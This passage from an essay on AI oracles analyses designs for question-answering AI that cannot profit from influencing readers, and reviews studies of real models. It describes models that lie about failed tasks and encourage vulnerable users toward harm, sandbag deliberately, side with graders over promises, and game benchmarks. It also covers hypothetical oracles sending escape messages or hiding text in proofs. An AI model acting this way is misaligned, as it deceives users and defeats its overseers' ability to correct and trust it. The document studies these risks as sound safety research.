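The blind oracle still has to account for readers who react to forecasts. One version predicts what would happen if readers saw a forecast from a simpler source instead of its own. Suppose that source always gives 20% for Bank A. The chance of a run would then be 26%, so the oracle announces 26%. Once depositors read that, the true chance becomes 30.8%. The oracle's forecast is wrong by almost five points, but it didn't choose the error to improve its score.

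A more sophisticated blind oracle might know that a system like itself was about to make a forecast without realising that it was that system. It would have to predict its double's forecast, which would depend on a prediction about another double, and so on until it reached a forecast that would come true. Nobody could be sure beforehand whether the forecast for Bank B would be 10% or 90%, but at least the oracle might not have chosen it to serve a goal.

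Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who made the proposal, think that training is unlikely to produce a fully blind oracle by default, and they don't know how to make it more likely. If developers train an oracle on historical questions, its own forecasts can't have affected the outcomes. A blind oracle and one that takes its effects into account could therefore give identical answers throughout training, and would start to differ only when people began to act on the forecasts.

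Training on live questions may produce either kind, depending on the method. Suppose an oracle starts by announcing 90% for banks like Bank A. Its developers see that runs follow 82% of the time, so they adjust the forecast to 82%, without considering that the adjustment will change the chance of a run. Runs now follow 75.6% of the time, so they adjust the forecast again, and it eventually settles at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that methods like this lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. With Bank B, forecasts that started below 60% would settle at 10%, and those that started above 60% would settle at 90%.

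Suppose the developers try many versions of the oracle and keep the one with the best record. For Bank A, a version that always announces 50% has an average error of 0.25, while one that always announces 100% has an average error of 0.1. The developers would keep the second, although nobody designed it to cause bank runs. A commenter in *predictors as agents*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, says that picking the best of many random settings favours self-fulfilling forecasters, but training by small local improvements doesn't necessarily do so.

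Developers are already training language models to forecast. In *Outcome-based reinforcement learning to predict the future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a fairly small model on recent prediction-market questions and news headlines, with rewards that depended on what happened. If a model's answers can't affect the events, this training gives it no practice in steering them. But if readers saw the answers and acted on them before the outcome was known, the model would get a higher reward for announcing 100% about Bank A than for announcing 50%. Training would reinforce the higher number even if the model had no information about why it scored better.

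Researchers could test this directly by showing a language model's forecasts to one group of readers and hiding them from another, then training separate copies of the model on the two sets of results. If the copy trained on results from the group that saw the forecasts drifted towards forecasts that made events more predictable, it would have learned to steer events. Hudson did something similar with neural networks on a very small scale, and suggests moving to more complex environments next, preferably with real-world data.

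Bengio and colleagues would prevent such learning by keeping a forecast's effects out of the training of the system that made it. Developers could add what happened to the data for a later system, but they couldn't use it to choose between versions of the current one. If several forecasts would each come true if announced, a separate program would select one by written criteria that people could inspect. This is a theoretical proposal, and its feedback rule covers only what developers do. Customers could still compare oracles by their published records, and for banks like Bank A, the oracle that announced runs as certain would have the better record.

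## Oracles designed to gain nothing from influence

Even if an oracle's owner can't stop its forecasts from affecting events, the owner may be able to design it so that it gains nothing from those effects. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs. The counterfactual oracle earns points only for answers that nobody reads, so it has no incentive to influence people. The low-bandwidth oracle may have that incentive, but it has to choose its answer from a short list, which limits how much it can influence them.

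### An oracle that can always talk its way out

Nobody knows how powerful AI will become or how easily an oracle could manipulate people through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore assume the worst on both counts. They reason that if a design is safe with an arbitrarily intelligent oracle, it should also be safe with a weaker one.

In their model, the oracle receives a question and chooses one output. Most outputs are ordinary answers, after which the episode ends. But at least one output, labelled *e*, would eventually lead people to release the oracle, which earns it the largest possible reward. Suppose a perfect answer earns 90 points and release earns 100. An oracle that maximises its reward will choose *e* whatever the question was, even if it has no dislike of being confined.

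The model includes no penalty for effort, and the oracle already knows which message would work, so the efficiency argument doesn't apply. The result follows directly from these assumptions, so the model is not evidence that a message like *e* exists. Its purpose is to test designs, and a design passes if the oracle has no reason to send *e* even when *e* would work.

An owner could pass the test by always deleting the answer and switching the oracle off. But then neither *e* nor a correct answer would earn anything, so the oracle would have no reason to answer correctly. The counterfactual oracle is meant to keep this safety while still rewarding accuracy.

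### Hiding one answer in a hundred

The counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The owner asks about something measurable, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer.
3. A random event, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure, sometimes hides the answer from everyone.
4. If the answer is hidden, an automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle's accuracy.
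5. If the answer isn't hidden, the oracle gets zero and shuts down. Only then do people read what it wrote.

If *E* is the erasure, *F* the quantity in question, *o* the oracle's answer and *S* a proper scoring rule, then:

Expected reward = P(*E*) × E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*] + (1 − P(*E*)) × 0

The second term is always zero, so the oracle can raise its reward only through the first, which concerns a world where nobody reads the answer. The answer can't change *F* in that world, so the oracle does best by reporting what it expects *F* to be if its answer stays hidden.

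Bank A from the previous section shows the difference this makes. If the oracle announces a probability *p* of a run, the true chance becomes 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Suppose the chance is 20% without a forecast, the owner hides 1% of answers, and a hidden forecast scores 1 minus its squared error. A message that isn't a forecast scores 0.

| Answer | Expected score if hidden | Reward if read | Expected reward |
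|---|---|---|---|
| "20%" | 0.84 | 0 | 0.0084 |
| "0%" | 0.80 | 0 | 0.0080 |
| "100%" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0020 |
| The message *e* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The oracle announces 20%. Hiding so few answers makes every reward tiny, but it shrinks them all by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. An oracle scored on the answers that people read would have done best by announcing 0% or 100%. Announcing 100% would have made a run 90% likely, compared with 26% after the announcement of 20%.

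The order of events in the last step is essential. If people read the answer while the oracle was still running and release earned it 1 point, *e* would have an expected reward of 0.99, more than a hundred times that of the honest forecast. The oracle must also be unable to influence the random event, because if it could get all its answers hidden, its expected reward would be 0.84 points per question instead of 0.0084.

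The grader has to be secure too. In *problems with counterfactual oracles*, an online discussion of the design, one participant objected that the design only moves the difficulty, because the owner now needs a grading machine that a superintelligence can't trick. The reply was that the grader can be extremely simple, because it only has to measure the distance between the oracle's number and the real one. A simple grader is harder to tamper with, but it doesn't address the participant's other fear, that the oracle might find a way to preserve itself before the shutdown.

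### Learning from the hidden answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the scoring method on a small neural network that learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When people saw it, a company earned 70% of that figure plus 60% of the network's prediction.

The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For example, if it correctly expected a company to earn 6 without publicity, the company earned 7.8 once people had read the forecast. The network would have had to predict 10.5 for its published forecast to be correct. So it learned to ignore its own influence, as intended, but its published forecasts were too low. The network was far too simple to try to manipulate anyone, so the experiment doesn't test the protection against *e*.

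Learning this way is slow. If the owner hides 1% of answers, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 answers. One participant in the discussion worried that an oracle that had barely started learning would give nearly random answers, most of which people would read, and might produce *e* by chance. Another thought the probability was infinitesimal as long as nothing pushed the oracle towards such a message, which seems right because nearly all random text is gibberish.

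A learning program might also treat the zeros as negative feedback, even though an oracle that gives the same excellent answer a hundred times would get a zero for all but about one of them. The participants agreed that developers could avoid this by skipping the learning step whenever people read the answer. Developers could also train the oracle on old data first and use the hidden answers to keep it up to date.

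### Forecasts for a world where nobody reads them

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if no one read its answer. Heitzig objects that once people do read it, the answer "describes the wrong world". In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will see the reply. The reply will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works, but a counterfactual oracle would tell her how the company would do if none of them had heard the forecast.

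His objection is much weaker when the owner wants a warning. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out wrong because people act on them. A town deciding whether to build a flood wall needs to know what will happen if nobody acts.

The automatic system must also have something to measure when the answer is hidden. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work, the oracle has a reason to answer well only if doctors test the treatment whenever they don't see the answer. The owner must therefore commit to doing, one time in a hundred, the work that the oracle was supposed to save.

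In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions in the post *Contest*. He warned that, in exchange for safety, owners of both designs can't ask whatever they like or discuss what a question means. His example was choosing among a million AI safety projects. The oracle predicts which team would most consistently beat the others, and the owner can use that advice whenever the answer isn't hidden. If it is hidden, the owner funds two randomly chosen teams for a year and compares them.

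According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best entries for the counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Armstrong found the suggestions of one participant, Wei Dai, the most useful. One was to ask the oracle for the best posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, during some future period. Researchers carry on writing if the answer is hidden, and otherwise they get to read their own future work early.

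Even this has risks. A commenter raised the possibility that another AI might write some of those future posts to manipulate people, in which case the oracle would deliver them. Wei Dai noticed that an oracle asked for future newspaper articles earns nothing for predicting a disaster bad enough to destroy its scoring system. Its forecasts could therefore leave out the worst events and give readers a false sense of security.

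### Hiding answers only in the oracle's calculations

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the owner permanently loses some answers, which Holtman's variant avoids. His oracle learns how the real world works, then does its calculations in an imaginary "planning world" where people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that best predicts events there and displays that answer in the real world.

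People in the real world never see a blank screen, so the oracle has no examples of how they react to one. The original design gets those examples when it hides answers. Holtman suggests that the oracle could instead learn from occasions when people received the answer to an unrelated question, which told them no more about the present question than a blank screen would have.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests a similar approach for a purely predictive AI, which would estimate the probability of an event on the assumption that its output is immediately deleted. But if the assumption contradicts what the AI learned in training, the probability is undefined and any number would count as correct. Hiding some real answers wastes them, but it avoids this problem by making the assumption true some of the time.

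### Asking again, or asking someone else

When an oracle's answer is erased, people will be tempted to ask another oracle the same question. That would undermine the design, because the first oracle would have to predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid it.

In *Oracle paper*, the discussion thread on their paper, a commenter proposed that the oracle should also assume that no one will read its future answers, so that asking again would do no harm. Armstrong replied that its answers would then describe a world where the user had asked repeatedly and got nothing each time. If 1% of answers are hidden, the chance of three blanks in a row is one in a million, and he expected "very frustrated behaviours" from anyone who got them. He preferred to hide fewer answers and keep the ban.

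A ban is harder to enforce when the oracles have different owners. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives a hypothetical example in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers on the assumption that nobody will read its own answer, but still takes into account that people will read the other's.

Suppose two such oracles forecast a run on Bank A. Each would adjust its forecast to the one it expected from the other, and they would be consistent only when both announced 50%. For Bank B, they could settle on either 10% or 90%, and either forecast would be accurate. Neither oracle gains by influencing depositors, so this is less alarming than an oracle that announces 100% to improve its score. But two counterfactual oracles could still cause a bank run that neither would have forecast alone.

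### An oracle that plans across questions

A commenter on the paper described a simple way to beat the design. The oracle could answer every question with *K*, a message that gets it released, and the user would eventually read it. If 1% of answers are hidden, the user has a 99% chance of reading *K* the first time.

Armstrong replied that each question is a separate episode. The oracle's reward is already fixed at zero by the time the user reads *K*, so an oracle that cares only about that reward gains nothing from what happens next. The commenter asked whether this assumed that the AI would behave well. Armstrong answered that "we hand the Oracle its utility", so in theory its designers can give it a goal that ends with the episode and, if it needs training, train it one episode at a time.

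This is a good reply for an oracle whose goal the designers write down, but another commenter found a possible gap. The oracle might treat its own choice as evidence about what similar oracles have done. If it sends *K*, then earlier oracles probably sent *K* too, and one of them may already be free and coming to release the others before they shut down. An oracle that considers only what its answer will cause can't gain this way, because its answer can't affect the past. So the designers would have to control how the oracle reasons about its choices as well as what it wants.

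Developers don't give a trained system its goal in this way. Wei Dai examines the trained version in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The oracle keeps learning while people use it, from examples picked at random after it has answered. Because it can't tell in advance which answers will be used for training, it can't behave well only on those. This is an advantage because, according to OpenAI, models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

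But the advantage applies only to systems that care about their score. If a trained system wanted release for its own sake and sent *K* in reply to every question, people would read it 99 times on average before the first hidden copy gave training a chance to correct the behaviour. Wei Dai lists this kind of mismatch between goal and score among several unsolved problems, and thinks the paper's description of its designs as "both safe and useful" is wrong or misleading.

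People in that discussion disagreed about whether training would produce a system that plans across questions. Gradient descent, the usual method, makes small changes that reduce the error on the present question, so it should gradually remove any habit of giving a worse answer now to get an easier question later. One participant contrasted this with a method that scrambles the whole network whenever it fails and leaves it unchanged when it succeeds. A network that lasts a long time under that method must keep succeeding, perhaps because its earlier answers led to easier questions.

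*Underspecification of Oracle AI* says many training methods would plausibly produce an oracle that cares only about the present question, but that nobody can yet guarantee this or test for it. Some trained systems do look further ahead. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research found that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose to avoid losing capabilities that would help with a long-term goal. However, GPT-5 was not trained as a counterfactual oracle, and the goals that testers put in its instructions strongly affected how deceptive it was.

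### Choosing from a short list

The owner of a low-bandwidth oracle restricts it to a list of permitted answers, which might be just "yes" and "no". This restriction doesn't depend on hiding anything. For a longer list, the owner can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. If *e* isn't on the list, the oracle has to choose the best of the remaining answers, even if *e* would serve its goal better.

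Because the owner reads every answer, this oracle can help with questions that have no objective measure of success. In Armstrong's funding example, it picks one team and the owner picks another at random. After a year, the oracle earns its reward if the owner thinks the team it picked did better.

However, limiting the oracle to a short list of answers doesn't prevent self-fulfilling predictions. If the only permitted forecasts for Bank A were 0%, 50% and 100%, the oracle would still score best by forecasting 0% or 100%. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise owners to avoid questions where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely. The safest questions have the same best answer whether or not the oracle replies.

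Harmless answers can also combine into a dangerous one. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine an owner who trusts answers of up to five bits, the equivalent of five yes-or-no choices, but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. The owner asks one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If the owner can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle, there is no problem. But if only the complete answer can be checked, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets them both released.

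One oracle could do the same over several questions if a single score covered them all, since twenty yes-or-no answers can form more than a million different messages. So this design also needs every question to be a separate episode, and it too would be unsafe if training produced an oracle that planned across episodes.

### A proof that nobody reads

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* takes these restrictions to an extreme. In an unfinished dialogue, Alice proposes safer and safer oracles while Bob finds fault with them. When she offers to ask the oracle only which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI, he objects that even a choice between two answers could steer the future towards a hostile AI.

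Alice finally suggests an oracle that proves theorems people have chosen in advance, using only the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. Nobody reads the proofs; a verifier checks each one and outputs 1 or 0, and then thermite destroys the verifier. The oracle could withhold a proof to turn a 1 into a 0, but it could not get a false statement accepted, however clever it was, as long as the axioms and the verifier are sound.

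Bob agrees that this "might actually work" but complains that the oracle is "now useless". Alice says it could tell them whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. His colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spend most of their time thinking up theorems, not proving them. He estimates such an oracle would have put some fields of mathematics decades ahead but his own only a week or a month. When Alice proposes letting the oracle suggest theorems, Bob worries it could slip a deadly trick into the design of future AIs.

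"Useless" is too strong for anyone with less ambitious aims than Bob's. Mathematicians had proved many results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so a single 1 from the verifier would have settled all of them. But people would have had to read the proof to learn any new method from it.

An oracle can communicate with anyone who reads its proof, even if every step is valid. When an entrant in Armstrong's contest assumed that a formally correct proof could contain no hidden messages, Armstrong replied that he could easily write one that did, by adding unnecessary lemmas and steps. If a proof of 17 million lines had one free choice between two equally good steps in every thousand lines, those choices could encode about 2,000 characters, roughly a page of English.

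Another commenter suggested accepting only the shortest possible proof. The oracle would also have to prove to the verifier that no shorter one existed, and people would see only the proof of the theorem. That would leave the oracle with very few free choices. But ruling out every shorter proof could be much harder than proving the theorem, so the owner might have to give up on the difficult theorems that made the oracle worth building.

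## Chatbots and test-taking models trained to score well

Armstrong's oracles are mostly theoretical, but people already ask chatbots questions, and developers train chatbots by scoring their answers, sometimes based on whether people liked them. Researchers can therefore study chatbots to see whether a real question-answering system uses subtle means when those means raise its score.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update because it flattered users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the old version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according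 to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The usual name for this behaviour is sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that pursues human approval "single-mindedly". Such a model resembles the single-minded oracle, but it pursues approval instead of a correct answer.

### What OpenAI rewarded

During training, OpenAI rates a model's responses with a set of reward signals, which cover things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also included changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its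 main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in how the training signals are weighted can make training favour flattery. Suppose a frank reply scores 9 out of 10 on the main signal and a flattering reply scores 7, while users rate the frank reply 5 and the flattering one 9. If user ratings make up a fifth of the total, the frank reply scores 8.2 and the flattering one 7.4. If they make up half, the frank reply scores 7 and the flattering one 8. Once their share exceeds one third, training makes flattery more common, even though the frank reply still scores higher on the main signal and nobody has asked for flattery.

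OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. In one test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But this kind of test counts thumbs-up clicks, stated preferences and usage, so a model that training had rewarded for pleasing people would also pass the test by pleasing people. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision, began adding tests for sycophancy, and promised to block future releases over problems such as deception or personality even when users' ratings looked good.

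The efficiency argument assumes a system whose only goal is to answer correctly. OpenAI rewarded correctness as one of several things, and the model's behaviour changed when the balance between those rewards changed. A developer who wants an oracle with only that goal would have to reward correctness alone.

The episode is much weaker evidence of the kind of manipulation people fear from an oracle. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-4o worked out how a compliment would affect its score. Flattering replies got better ratings, so training made them more frequent.

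A person who gets bad advice may not care whether the system flattered them out of habit or as part of a plan, but the two kinds of system would behave differently later. A system with a habit of flattery would keep flattering even when there was nothing to gain, and would have no other approach ready if flattery stopped working. A system that planned its flattery would stop when it no longer helped and look for another approach.

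### A chatbot that learned whom to mislead

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a study of chatbots trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on conversations with especially high or low ratings, then collected new ones. Most of the harmful behaviour they saw was absent at the start and appeared within a few rounds.

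They built four kinds of conversation, each lasting only one or two exchanges:

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful thing the user wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to put the user off booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A user who took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
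| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The booking chatbot comes closest to the hard question in the efficiency argument. Its booking software always returned an error that the user couldn't see, so the chatbot could never book a flight. Claiming that it had booked one took no more effort than admitting that it hadn't, so a system that tried to save effort would lie too.

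A short horizon did not help here and may have made things worse. A traveller with no ticket eventually finds out, so a chatbot scored on the whole trip would have lost points for the lie. Williams and colleagues list among the weaknesses of user feedback that people rate an answer before its bad effects appear. Designers who end an oracle's horizon with its answer remove its incentive for long schemes, but also its incentive to avoid lies that are discovered later.

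For the therapy chatbot, the researchers made only some of the simulated users reward encouragement to do something harmful, since it is unrealistic to suppose that everybody would. The background information described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them to do harmful things and to give the others appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

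Telling the two kinds of user apart could add very little to the chatbot's score. If 20 users in every 1,000 reward encouragement and 980 reward frank advice, a chatbot that is frank with everyone pleases 980 people, and one that distinguishes the groups can please all 1,000. A model with eight billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, still picked up the difference from cues in text it had to read anyway, and its score included no penalty for the effort. The sceptic in the debate about escape had thought that modelling a reader's reactions would take far too much effort for so small a gain.

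Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety training made little difference, even when it supplied three quarters of the data. They also had a second model remove conversations with harmful replies before the chatbot learned from them, which often helped. In the booking conversations, though, the chatbot stopped claiming success and started discouraging people from travelling, with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

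Training could have led the chatbot to switch methods when the old one was blocked, as a planner would, even if the chatbot had no plan. Its replies varied slightly at random, the filter removed the obvious lies, and the replies about the weather got through and earned good ratings.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained therapy chatbot write down its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, and quite often it was openly willing to deceive people for their own benefit. The researchers compare this to how people find reasons for what they already want to do. They don't treat the written reasoning as proof of intent, because it may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

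Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained therapy chatbot scored the same as the original model, because misbehavior with so few users hardly affects an average.

The study's main limitations are that its users were simulated and that the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They call the conversations about risky choices unrealistic. But they found similar behaviour in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on ratings from real people can lead a model to mislead its raters about factual and coding questions, which are closer to an oracle's job than therapy is. In the later GPT-4o update, real users' ratings pushed a widely used model in the same general direction, though OpenAI had changed several things at once and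 could not say how much the ratings had contributed.

### Persuasive answers and accurate ones

A thumbs-up is a crude sign that an answer influenced its reader. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured that influence directly. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

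The models moved opinions by 8.3 points on average when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Psychological techniques did less well, and two of them, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the basic instruction. Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

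The battery questioner's oracle is allowed to send only one text. The experiments tested a similar restriction by having some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. The messages alone still moved opinions by about 7 points, so limiting an oracle to one text would weaken its influence but not remove it.

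Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims for accuracy. Overall, 81% were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations the researchers could find, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which six or seven (nearly 30%) were false, compared with about one false claim per conversation in the average condition.

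The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Models were more persuasive when they made more claims, and a model that produces many claims quickly gets more of them wrong.

One training method shows how this can happen without any intention to mislead. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change the reader's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. In open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, though neither model was trained to favor false claims. This is the selection effect that *Tools versus agents* described in theory.

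More persuasive models aren't always less accurate. Among open models given the same further training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate the most successful conversations raised the accuracy of their claims by nearly 5 percentage points, but didn't make the models more persuasive. The trade-off appeared mainly when the researchers selected for persuasion or instructed models to persuade. This is a reason to score an oracle's answers against the facts wherever possible, rather than by how convinced the reader is.

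Every model in these experiments was told to persuade, so the results measure ability and can't show whether a model would try to persuade anyone if it were told only to answer. Models have since become more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was better at changing people's minds on social and political issues. This is far more systematic evidence than Yudkowsky's five games in which he tried to talk his way out of a box. But shifting someone's view of a housing policy by ten points is much easier than persuading a guard to do the one thing the guard is there to prevent.

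### Models that aim at the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hand-picked example from an unfinished version of o3, an OpenAI model. A user asked for an odd number, but technical information attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model knew the obvious correct answer to the user's request but decided to satisfy the grader.

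Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI treat reward-seeking as a matter of how far a model represents its grader and how far its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This is narrower than scoring well, since a chatbot trained to score well may flatter users without having any concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model would change its behaviour if it came to believe that the grader rewarded something else.

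Reward-seeking is visible only when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want, but simply telling a model that the two differ doesn't work well as a test. Models often recognise that they are being tested, and one chose what users preferred, reasoning that graders would reward that choice.

The researchers therefore changed what the models believed, in three steps:

1. They generated thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
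2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

If *R* is how often a copy does a certain thing, the measure is:

Gap = *R*(the grader wants it, leadership doesn't) − *R*(leadership wants it, the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to mention both authorities because, if they mentioned only the grader, a well-meaning model might assume that users wanted the same thing and go along with it for their sake.

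To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified the grader and leadership models in all four sets of coding tasks. It was less reliable for the user model, which appeared to side slightly with the grader in three of the four. The researchers attributed this partly to the underlying model, which already leaned towards the grader.

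They then applied the method to four snapshots of o3 from a single training run, which used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. At first they tested trivial preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. The tendency to favour the grader grew as training went on, but there was much less change when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities.

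Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, and then received a programming task it could complete only with that tool. The table shows the share of attempts in which it broke its promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
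| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot kept its promise more reliably than the early one when it believed the grader valued honesty. More training had made the model's honesty depend on the grader, rather than simply making it dishonest. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, produced the same pattern.

This is the most direct evidence so far against the premise that a trained system's only goal is to answer correctly. A reward-seeking oracle would still answer correctly if it expected a program to check its answer, but it might not if it expected a tired person to check it.

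The late snapshot was not a publicly available product, and most of the tasks were short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. For example, the early snapshot broke its promise less often after training on either set of documents than before, probably because both sets mentioned honesty so often.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks where it was possible to cheat by editing the tests. Both had learned to cheat. On a question of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other. The invented documents never mentioned the cheating, so the first model at least seems to have learned something broader than this one way of cheating.

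All the evidence that reward-seeking grew during ordinary training comes from one run of one model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training, but did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result might mean only that the model hadn't absorbed the documents. The result still counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

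### Why training might favour reward-seeking

*Scheming AIs* and earlier work mostly argued about this in words. Some researchers now treat it as a selection problem, in which training makes some patterns of thinking more common and others rarer. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* draws diagrams of what each pattern leads to, including whether it leads to its own reinforcement. How likely a pattern was before training also matters, because training can't reinforce something that never occurs.

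*Physics of RL* applies the same idea to reward-seeking in a simple mathematical model, and hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 tasks. If all the tasks are alike, a habit that suits them is useful in all 1,000. If there are 100 kinds of task, with ten of each, a habit specialised to one kind is useful in only ten, but working out what the grader rewards is still useful in all 1,000. In the mathematical model, reward-seeking can therefore win out over specialised habits even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more variety is needed, following roughly a power law.

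Doing what the user intended, like seeking reward, is useful on every kind of task. Training on varied tasks might explain why a model learns a general strategy instead of a collection of habits, but it doesn't explain why that strategy should be reward-seeking rather than helpfulness. A reward-seeker scores higher than a helpful model only when the grader makes mistakes, so an oracle trained on varied questions with reliable marking might be as safe as the defender of the efficiency argument hopes.

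Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to make such arguments more rigorous. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait such as flattery or reasoning about the grader more or less common during training. The paper tests the framework on several training set-ups. If it works on the largest models, developers could find out which part of their training is spreading a bad trait and change that part. At present, they mostly notice the trait afterwards and train against it. That is risky with a reward-seeker, which may learn only that this particular grader penalizes the trait. Bengio and colleagues would avoid the problem by training for truth instead of reward.

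### Test-takers with tools

Some models have gone further than wording an answer to suit the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which a model got unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is hard to explain as a habit like flattery, because the model gave up some accuracy to influence what a possible reader would conclude. According to the efficiency argument, an oracle would not bother with such subtle means.

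Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that cheating by models has sometimes caused real-world incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test tried to get a benchmark's solutions from another company's systems. These models were agents with tools, and OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards, so they could try to reach the answers in ways an oracle could not.

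None of the systems in these studies is a pure oracle. ChatGPT holds conversations and remembers its users, the booking chatbot could operate software, and the o3 snapshots could edit files. The therapy chatbot comes closest, since it gave a single reply and had no tools. It learned to tell vulnerable people what they wanted to hear, but it was rewarded when the person it advised gave a thumbs-up, and its score didn't depend on whether the advice was right.

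## Scientist AI, a present-day proposal for a system without goals

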